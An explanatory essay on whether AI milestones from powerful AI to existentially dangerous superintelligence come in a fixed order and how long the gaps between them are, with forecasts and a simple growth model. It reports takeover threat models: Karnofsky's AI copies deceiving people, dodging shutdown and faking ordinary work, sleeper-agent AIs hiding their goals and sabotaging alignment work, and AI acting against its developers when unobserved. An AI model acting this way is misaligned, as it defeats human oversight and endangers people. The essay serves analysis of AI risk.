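# The order of AI milestones from powerful AI to existentially dangerous superintelligence, and what the gaps between them mean for risk

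## The four milestones and the argument about their order

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually give a year when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing most office work or thinking as well as people do. Other forecasts give a year for a catastrophe. People often confuse the two in public argument. "AGI by 2030" is a forecast that by 2030 there will be artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. For "everyone dead by 2030" to come true, AI would also have to get from doing human work to being able to overpower humanity, some AI would have to try, and the people working to stop it would have to fail.

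It is easy to find forecasts of AI capability mixed up with claims about extinction. ControlAI's *Extinction from AI*, a campaign page about what experts mean by that phrase, includes a forecast that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", almost certainly by 2030. That forecast gives a date for a capability, and it could come true without anyone dying.

The time between the two events depends on which milestones lie between them, whether those milestones come in a fixed order, and how long the gaps are. A gap is the calendar time between one milestone and the next.

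### The milestones

Powerful AI can do a large share of valuable expert work but doesn't match people at every cognitive task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much better at nearly all of them than the best people or large organisations of people. Existentially dangerous superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe if it tried, despite the defences people have at the time.

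The clause about defences means the fourth milestone depends on the state of the world as well as on the AI. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). Suppose helpful AIs notice that a certain virus could become a superpathogen, and millions of AIs then work on vaccines against it. The first AI both clever and hostile enough to use the virus could no longer do so, though it might have ended humanity if it had arrived before the vaccines.

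The phrase "powerful AI" comes from Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers it to "AGI", which he finds imprecise and weighed down with science fiction. He means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which is much stronger than AI that does a lot of expert work. It can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and complete tasks on its own that take days or weeks. It has no body, though it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies that work separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This is the "country of geniuses" mentioned on the ControlAI page.

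Powerful AI in the weaker sense has arguably begun to arrive. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists several achievements of frontier systems. One system produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and another translated a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks.

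Definitions of AGI vary even more. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that definition and still fail at many things that nobody pays for. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to systems "generally smarter than humans", which sounds like a higher bar but is vaguer.

Google DeepMind treats AGI as a scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a system as "Competent" when it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Genewein and colleagues place AGI at the "Competent" level, roughly that of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first AGI will be superhuman at many of these tasks,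 since current models already are.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely stopped using the term "AGI". Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead predicts more exact milestones, including AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. When the group does use the term, as in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, it means this milestone. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* requires even more of AGI, namely a level of intelligence that no single human has, only large groups of top experts combined.

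Most authors start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, quoted by the introductory site AISafety.info, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The AI Futures Project quantifies "greatly" by requiring the gap between an ASI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with organisations. Their ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and should do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The 2010 limit stops the imagined experts from building an ASI to solve the problem for them. A system that only reaches expert level in every domain falls between their AGI and their ASI, though they allow that it would arguably already be a kind of superintelligence.

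So even the first step of the order depends on definitions. In the weaker sense of "powerful AI", it comes before AGI more or less by definition. In Amodei's sense, and with DeepMind's meaning of AGI, AGI comes first, because a machine as good as the median person arrives well before one that is smarter than Nobel laureates and runs in millions of copies. Two people can also agree on "AGI by 2030" while one means an AI comparable to a competent office worker and the other means one comparable to a whole research institute. Even a shared definition would not settle when AGI had been reached. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a DeepMind paper, finds that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

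### Terms for talking about the risk

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove would count, even if billions of people were alive under it. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, this can take a few months, or much longer if progress has to wait for more computing power.

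The point of no return is the moment after which people could no longer stop AI from causing an existential catastrophe, whether or not anyone has yet been harmed. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander defines it as the point at which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Either the AI could eliminate them immediately, or AI already controls so much of government and the economy that people can no longer coordinate to change course. He adds in a footnote that the AI must be able to survive afterwards, with a plan for running power stations and data centres without humans.

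A median forecast is the year by which the forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of having happened, not a prediction that it will happen in that year. Alexander, who defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median is 2034, but the single scenario he finds most likely has AGI arriving in 2031, and he gives a 25% chance that it arrives after 2045 or never.

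### The sequencing argument

The case for expecting a long stretch between AGI and mortal danger has five parts.

1. The milestones come in order: powerful AI, AGI, superintelligence, existentially dangerous superintelligence.
2. Each gap is longer than the last.
3. Killing humanity is much harder than doing human work, even the best human work.
4. People are strongly motivated to prevent their own destruction, and will use the time between milestones to do so.
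5. The danger therefore comes well after AGI, and the probability of catastrophe by a given year is lower than AGI timelines suggest.

The fifth statement, the conclusion, strictly requires only that the gap before the last milestone be long. The second premise is stronger than necessary, because it describes a pattern across the whole sequence.

Alexander's 2023 essay comes nearest to stating the whole argument. He grants that an AI with inhuman goals could become clever enough to invent superweapons and kill everyone, and he calls such an AI the world-killer. It would have to invent the weapons alone and in secret, with people ready to switch it off if they noticed. Einstein and von Neumann could not have done that, he argues, so many generations of AI should come first, some of them at least as clever as those two, and people should be able to get useful work out of these AIs. They could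 work on defences against superweapons and on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people want, and they would do so openly, with all the computing power and data people could give them. Or their failures might frighten everyone into slowing down. For Alexander, the key question is whether the world-killer arrives before or after AIs good enough to prevent it, and he thinks it would arrive after them.

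That covers the first, third and fourth premises and part of the fifth, but not the second. Alexander imagined about a decade between human-genius-level AI and the world-killer, and did not claim that each gap would be longer than the one before. He still put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about 33% at the time.

Other writers support individual premises. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gives a reason to doubt that progress will keep speeding up, which supports the second premise. He expects AI to help build better AI, but with less effect than one might imagine, because factors other than intelligence, such as the speed of experiments, will come to limit the pace. *Contra EY*, a reply to the prominent pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes a similar argument about the final gap, claiming that novel physical engineering takes thirty years or more to develop, however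 smart the AI that designs it. On the third premise, *Why I don't believe in doom* argues that even an Einstein-like mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human one and never tired might find no plan that would probably work, probably kill everyone, and leave almost no room for error or retaliation.

Amodei gives the fourth premise qualified support in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He thinks humanity's odds are good if people "act decisively and carefully", but it is far from certain that they will.

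The conclusion concerns dated risk, the probability of catastrophe by a stated year. Eventual risk, the probability that the catastrophe ever happens, could stay high however long the gaps are. When defending *The bullseye framework*, a case against AI doom, the pseudonymous blogger titotal conceded that the case was aimed mostly at imminent and certain doom, and that the longer run is much harder to predict.

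### The opposing argument

The rival argument is that AI research is itself cognitive work, so an AI that does human work well can also make better AI, which can then do more of the research. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Despite his 2024 footnote, Amodei said in January 2026 that it was already under way, with AI writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up the company's progress. He thought AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation without human help.

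If the self-improvement loop is strong enough, each advance shortens the gap before the next. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the rate of growth keeps rising, though they expect frictions to slow it at some point. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) says that AGI could turn into ASI through recursive self-improvement. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues that AGI able to do science and engineering will probably far exceed human intelligence as soon as anyone can build it, or very soon after, which would leave almost no time to prepare.

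Killing everyone may be very hard, but an AI that has escaped human control can take its time, and it might escape early. AISafety.info notes that an AI could become uncontrollable through hacking or manipulation alone, without being an AGI. Alexander thinks superhuman persuasion might be the easiest way to the point of no return, and might come before full superintelligence. Amodei goes further, writing that powerful AI, which he describes as a country of geniuses in a datacenter, would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. If he is right, the first milestone, as he defines it, is close to being the same machine as the last. He is claiming that powerful AI would be able to take over, and does not think a takeover is inevitable, or even that first principles make it probable.

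In Alexander's account of the pessimists' reply to his essay, human motivation would not be enough because people would have nothing to react to. The pessimists worry about sleeper agents, AIs that have the wrong goals and are clever enough to hide them. If asked to solve alignment, these AIs would offer a convincing but wrong solution, and they would avoid any failure that would alert the world. Defences they built would be like an anti-Soviet army unit staffed entirely by Soviet spies. Even without sleeper agents, the time between useful AI and deadly AI would be very short if superweapons turned out to be easy to invent.

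The opposing conclusion is that the point of no return comes soon after AGI, even if the deaths come years later, so AGI timelines are a reasonable guide to when humanity's fate is settled.

Some of the disagreement is about whether anyone can reason usefully about the gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published an essay called *The Problem*. One commenter on the essay argued that a three-year window before ASI makes the analysis far more complicated. After doing that analysis, the commenter thought an AI takeover was about three times less likely. The reply was that people who plan around such a window are too sure they know what it will look like.

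## Whether the milestones must come in a fixed order

The sequencing argument starts from the premise that powerful AI, AGI, superintelligence and existentially dangerous superintelligence will arrive in that order. Part of this premise is true by definition. The rest is a prediction about which abilities engineers will build first, and it could be wrong.

### Order by definition and order in fact

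A system that is much better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks also matches them at those tasks, so any superintelligence is also an AGI and superintelligence can't arrive before AGI. Powerful AI likewise can't arrive after AGI, unless AGI is defined as matching only the median person, who can't do most expert work. An existentially dangerous superintelligence is a superintelligence by definition, so it can't arrive before the first superintelligence.

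Each milestone comes no later than the next, but two could arrive on the same day. This order holds only if everyone uses the same list of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its abilities. It tests ten areas, including reasoning, mathematics and memory. Each area counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. A system far better than any human in nine areas but unable to store new long-term memories would score at most 90%, so it would not be an AGI. It might already count as superintelligent under Bostrom's definition, which requires far exceeding human performance in "virtually all" domains.

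The last link matters most for risk. If the fourth milestone isn't limited to superintelligence, it becomes the first AI of any kind that could cause an existential catastrophe if it tried. That milestone has no fixed place in the order because it depends on skills such as hacking, weapon design and deception. The definition of AGI doesn't guarantee that these skills come later than other abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test, such as remembering the plot of a film.

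They make a similar point themselves: "Some types of strategically relevant AI can arrive before or after AGI." Their list has seven types, with AGI in the middle:

- pandemic AI, which can design and make new pathogens capable of starting a pandemic
- cyberwarfare AI, which can plan and carry out complex attacks on infrastructure such as power grids and financial systems
- self-sustaining AI, which can keep itself running indefinitely, gather resources and defend itself
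- AGI
- recursive AI, which can do all the research needed to produce markedly better AI, with no human input
- superintelligence
- replacement AI, which does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks

The qualifier "some types" is right, since superintelligence can't come before AGI on a shared list of tasks. The milestones form a partial order, in which only some pairs have a fixed sequence. Powerful AI comes no later than AGI, AGI no later than superintelligence, and superintelligence no later than existentially dangerous superintelligence. Replacement AI can't come before something very close to AGI, because "almost every task" includes almost every cognitive one.

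Most other pairs of milestones can come in either order. Pandemic AI, cyberwarfare AI, self-sustaining AI and recursive AI can arrive in any order, and each can come before or after AGI. Recursive AI could come before AGI because AI research requires programming and good judgement about experiments but not a sense of rhythm, which is also on the AGI test. Recursive AI would probably come before superintelligence, though people might build superintelligence without it. Superintelligence might come years before replacement AI if there weren't yet enough cheap robots to do the world's physical work, or cheap robots with roughly human minds might come first.

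### Systems that are dangerous before AGI

Cyberwarfare is the clearest example of an AI ability that has developed ahead of others. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), this rating means the model can find unknown security flaws in several well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step.

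The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Unlike in earlier tests, the institute hadn't planted a way in, so the model had to find its own. This falls a little short of cyberwarfare AI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, because the target was a company network rather than a power grid.

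Pandemic AI seems further off. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of tests in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on hard scientific problems. One involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. No team's report has yet scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that the model was below its next threshold for biological danger.

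Neither ability amounts to existential danger, because humanity would survive many of the effects that count as "strategically relevant". To show that the order could change in a way that matters for existential risk, someone has to explain how a system well short of superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe.

*Weak AGIs Kill Us First aka. Deadly pre-Superintelligence*, a post by the pseudonymous writer yrimon on the forum LessWrong, tracks two properties of an AI system, its intelligence (how good it is at reaching goals) and its purposefulness (how consistently it pursues them). The post uses "AGI" loosely enough to include existing chatbots, so a weak AGI may be a long way from matching people at nearly everything. The risk depends on whether copies of the system, in different conversations with different people, all pursue the same goal. If they don't, people could use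 some copies to guard against others. Shared memory, training on long tasks and letting copies delegate to each other would make a common goal more likely.

As a purposeful system becomes more intelligent, it passes two thresholds. At the first, it can get away with things its makers forbid, because it can tell when nobody is watching. At the second, it can solve the alignment problem for its own successor, so it can build a better AI and trust it to share its goals. Between the two, the system can do harm in secret, but a stronger AI threatens its goals as much as people's, so it might try something desperate. In one of yrimon's examples, a model urges all its users to lobby politicians against the release of the next model, which would at least alert everyone. Elsewhere the post mentions an AI that bribes people into starting a nuclear war.

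Only the desperate acts support the post's title. In the main route to disaster that yrimon describes, the system still becomes superintelligent first. Once it can align a successor, it improves itself until it can take over. One commenter doubted that there would be a desperate period, because an AI assistant trying to finish its current task might improve itself without checking that its goals would survive. A weak system would then become a strong one directly, and the usual order would hold.

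Two other commenters thought an attacker wouldn't need superintelligence. One guessed that an IQ of about 200 might be enough to construct a virus. The other thought deepfakes could persuade a missile crew to fire, but expected an AI to wait until robots could maintain the infrastructure it ran on. Both comments are short, and neither commenter explained how the attack would kill everyone rather than a great many people.

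### Human-level AI in very large numbers

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, uses "defeat" literally, to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Karnofsky leaves aside why AIs would coordinate against people and asks who would win if they did.

The argument depends on the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky starts from Ajeya Cotra's report on how much computation human-level AI might need, and supposes that such an AI arrives around 2036 and can do anything a remote worker can. Training it takes 10^30 operations, and each copy then needs 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. If training took a year, the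 same hardware could run about 300 million copies for the following year.

That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run each copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using her figure for that input alone would leave about 30 million copies. He notes that using her central estimates throughout would have put the total above 300 million, because the computation for training would rise by even more.

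The first year's copies could add to their number by earning money to rent more hardware and by finding ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky thinks the population could quickly reach billions of copies, each with the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader, and that together they might have an economy as large as the human one.

Karnofsky grants that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off the servers, but he expects a large population of them to find somewhere safe to run. They might use deception, threats or sincere promises to recruit human allies, who would rent property and servers for them. Or they might stay on a company's own machines and fake the signs of ordinary work. They would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning, much as rebels avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. Running only a few AIs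 would not be safe either, because one that hacked into enough servers could copy itself, make money and grow from there.

Another objection is that many companies and governments would have AIs, and these would keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between AIs is no help if they all side against people. That is true, but much of the force of his argument comes from assuming that they will. Hundreds of millions of AIs with different goals, or with goals close to those of their users, would not act together as a single force.

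Whether any of this breaks the order depends on what counts as one system. The DeepMind definition of superintelligence requires AI that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts. A few hundred million expert-level copies, working together well, might meet it as a group even though no single copy did. Superintelligence would then still come before existential danger, but the gap between AGI and superintelligence would be only the time needed to start and organise the copies, since the developer would already have the hardware it had just used for training. So Karnofsky's argument weakens the assumption of a long gap more than it weakens the order itself.

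### Two milestones in one release

AI models can pass more than one threshold between one release and the next. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of games meant to test general reasoning, every leading system scored below 1%, according to R&D World. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the foundation's own software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. On the British institute's simulated network, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished.

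Although none of these thresholds is AGI or superintelligence, they show that released models can go from hopeless to nearly perfect at something with no public stage in between. If AGI and superintelligence arrived in the same model, the order would still hold by definition, but there would be no gap in which to learn from AGI's failures or use AGI to prepare defences. The developer might have weaker versions from partway through training, but those would help only if someone tested them and was willing to stop.

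### Jagged capability and the date of AGI

The models of late 2026 are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

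Alpöge wrote in an announcement that he had pointed Claude towards a useful analogy, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the hypothesis so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for a proof with AI's help, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

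Models do much worse at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had already scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Nearly all the other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

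The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models. It also dates from August, three months before the Riemann proof. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* thought both the researchers and the model could have done better, since the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal and the model had used little computation and no web search. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

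*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), another test of research judgement, found the opposite. It gave models a fixed problem in AI research and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, could match the best human expert's results with less than half the computing power. The results may differ because the model in TasteVal saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, while in TASTE it had to judge proposals that nobody had carried out. So AI's abilities are jagged even within a single job, and it can be better than experts at deciding how to investigate a question but worse at deciding which question to investigate.

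AI performance on ordinary work is uneven too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that led its index of AI capabilities.

AI abilities are so uneven that the date of AGI depends heavily on how one combines them. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, a model from 2025, an overall score of 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the overall score, which can hide a disabling weakness. If AGI requires even the weakest ability to be good enough, it will arrive later than the overall score suggests.

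Even the software around a model can change when AGI is said to have arrived. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI announced the "AGI era" based on the ARC-AGI-3 score from its own software, but ARC Prize, whose software had given a much lower score, said it was not claiming AGI. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, defines AGI as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI by that definition, or "Jagged AGI".

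Superintelligence has the same problem, because it also requires "nearly all" tasks. Each milestone is better thought of as a spread of dates, one for each ability, with a fairly arbitrary cutoff for how many abilities are enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) concludes that AGI has no clear finish line, and that governments should watch for particular dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research without human help.

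Jaggedness also makes it more likely that AGI and superintelligence will arrive close together. Suppose an AI system already surpasses the best humans at mathematics, hacking and much else, and lacks only long-term memory to count as an AGI. Once its developer solves memory, the system will be an AGI, and it could already be most of the way to superintelligence.

### Whether general ability restores the order

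One reply is that separate skills, however impressive, aren't enough for a workable plan. To overpower humanity, an AI would have to choose a method, carry it out over a long time, hide what it was doing, deal with surprises and avoid being switched off. It would need all of these abilities together, and weakness in any one could ruin the plan. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, in which a defective part limits the power of the whole. On this view, existential danger requires general ability and should come roughly after AGI, even if particular dangerous skills come first.

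Current models fit this picture fairly well. In Anthropic's biology tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at telling which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but very unwise, because it can solve extremely hard problems and then misjudge what the user wanted.

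People disagree about how long this will last. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including making better AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not weapons-grade but may become so through the same process. Understanding AI raises the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code. A model could then solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding.

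Yudkowsky's own condition gives the reply some support. A computer can check a proof, and a hacker can find out at once whether an attack has worked, but nobody can practise defeating humanity thousands of times and learn from the failures. A plan for doing it would be more like the untried proposals in TASTE than a theorem. But if AI that is good at testable things can also build better AI, AI might soon gain the judgement it lacks.

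The reply is also weaker than it seems, because a takeover would need several abilities at once but not everything on the AGI test. A system that was good at planning, deception, hacking and long-term memory could be very dangerous while still failing at visual puzzles or musical rhythm. It could also hire or deceive people to do what it couldn't. The order is least certain when a person directs the attack, because someone who uses pandemic AI to make a weapon supplies the plan and the judgement, and needs the AI only for the skills they lack.

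## Why the gaps might shrink or grow

The second premise of the sequencing argument is that each gap is longer than the one before. A gap's length is the distance between two milestones divided by the speed of progress, so gaps grow only if the distances grow faster than progress speeds up. People who expect a long final gap usually argue that overpowering humanity is much harder than doing human work, while those who expect a short one usually argue that AI will by then be speeding up progress by doing the research. Both could be right, and the gap's length would then depend on which effect was larger.

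### A simple model of the feedback loop

Economists have an equation for how fast research advances, and several recent models of AI progress start from it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to a 1995 theory of economic growth. In slightly different notation, it is:

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · L^λ

- A is the level of AI software, measured by its efficiency. When A doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI work.
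- dA/dt is the rate at which A rises over time.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- k is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra researchers help, and is at most 1. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, they make less than that, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.
- β (beta) is how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves. It is greater than 0.

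If the amount of research labour stays the same, software improves by a smaller percentage each year, because the easy ideas go first. That can change once AI does the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L, and treating the fixed stock of computers as part of k, gives:

dA/dt = k · A^(1+λ−β)

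Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Doublings get quicker if λ is larger than β, because the extra AI researchers more than make up for the harder ideas, and slower if β is larger.

Suppose AI takes over the research when it reaches AGI, and the first doubling after that takes 12 months. Suppose also that superintelligence is 5 doublings beyond AGI, and existentially dangerous superintelligence is 10 doublings beyond that. If each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, the first five take 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and 4.9 months, or about 40 months in total, and the next ten take only about 18 months. If each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last, the first five take about 7 years and the next ten take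 about 65 years.

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | AGI to superintelligence | Superintelligence to existential danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 40 months | 18 months |
| 0.95 times | 54 months | 75 months |
| The same | 60 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 times | 89 months | 775 months |

In the second row, progress keeps accelerating, but the last gap is still longer than the one before it because it contains twice as many doublings. With these distances, the last gap is shorter only if each doubling takes less than about 0.91 times as long as the previous one. AI therefore has to speed up AI research by enough to outweigh the extra doublings. If both gaps were five doublings long, any acceleration would make the second one shorter.

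The results are also very sensitive to λ and β. Changing λ − β from about 0.32 to about −0.26 moves the result from 18 months to 65 years. Telling these futures apart would require quite precise estimates of both numbers.

The assumption that the first doubling takes 12 months matters less, because changing it lengthens or shortens both gaps by the same proportion. Genewein and colleagues estimate that AI algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, which is a doubling every seven or eight months. Starting at that speed would shorten every gap in the table by a little over a third, but the last gap would still be longer than the first in the same rows.

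The number of doublings is the least certain input, because nobody has seen either milestone. The example's fifteen doublings between AGI and existential danger multiply A by about 33,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that GPT-4 took 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2, which came out about four years earlier. Effective compute means computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so doubling A on the same computers also doubles effective compute. The increase in the example is therefore smaller than the increase from GPT-2, which could barely write coherently, to GPT-4, which could answer questions on almost any subject.

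### What the simple model leaves out

In this model, AI progress means greater efficiency, which allows more and more researchers to run but doesn't make them more intelligent. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". An AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent, and presumably would when that helped more than improving efficiency. Ord therefore treats the model as something of a lower bound on how explosive progress could be.

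The model also keeps the number of computers fixed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips have multiplied computing power per dollar by about 1.5 a year, and that spending on AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Together with better algorithms, this makes effective compute grow about tenfold a year. If the hardware trends continued after AGI, progress would be faster than the model predicts. If investors lost patience, progress would lose some of the speed people are used to.

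A limit on software would matter too. At a ratio of 0.8, infinitely many doublings would take 60 months in total, so the model has A reaching infinity after five years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would really happen. The curve would flatten at some point, and the gaps would stop shrinking. But if the limit is far above the level needed for existential danger, the curve would flatten too late to reduce that danger.

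The model also leaves out waiting time. Ord's main addition is the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to an improved one that can do the next round of research. He shows that A can't grow to infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly falls towards zero. If the generation time stays constant, A remains finite at every date, even if each improvement is bigger than the last. He expects accelerating growth to end roughly when developers can't shorten the generation time any further.

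Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. If dA/dt equals A multiplied by its own logarithm, each doubling takes less time than the last, but the doubling times shrink so slowly that their sum has no limit. Later gaps between milestones could then still be shorter than earlier ones, without any date by which every milestone, however advanced, must have been reached.

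A minimum generation time doesn't guarantee a gap between milestones. If each generation takes months, a milestone that is several generations away can't arrive within weeks. But if each generation is a larger step than the one before, a single step could go past both AGI and superintelligence.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model describes the same feedback loop in more detail, with three stages between today's AI and superintelligence. First, AI automates coding. Then it automates research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. Finally, AI researchers better than any human improve AI until it reaches superintelligence.

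In this model, AI automates research gradually, whereas the simple equation assumes that AI already does all of it. The model's main measure of progress is effective compute. As it rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, and the model adds the work of human programmers and AI agents to get total coding labour. The speed of automation depends partly on how the difficulty of tasks varies. AI might learn to do almost all tasks at about the same level of ability, or it might still fail at some tasks long after it has mastered most of the others.

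The first milestone is an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways to estimate how capable such an AI must be. The original method used the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but it was unclear what length would be enough. The forecasters now prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The third method uses the leading AI company's revenue.

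The same update made very fast takeoffs less likely. Earlier versions of the model assumed that a better algorithm improved the AI as soon as someone found it. In practice, a developer has to train a new AI to get the benefit, and the updated model simulates those training runs. Ord's point about generation time is similar. The training time lengthens the gap between AGI and superintelligence somewhat but doesn't stop progress from accelerating.

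The forecasters adjust the model's results. Lifland moves its takeoff forecasts earlier because it leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Halstead makes one adjustment that can shorten the period between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, and another that can lengthen it. The first allows for automated hardware research by capping the period at a length drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. The second allows for unknown steps that have to happen one after another by giving a 25% chance that the period can't be shorter than six months.

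### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far on whether the loop is working comes from a study of Anthropic. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks in 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

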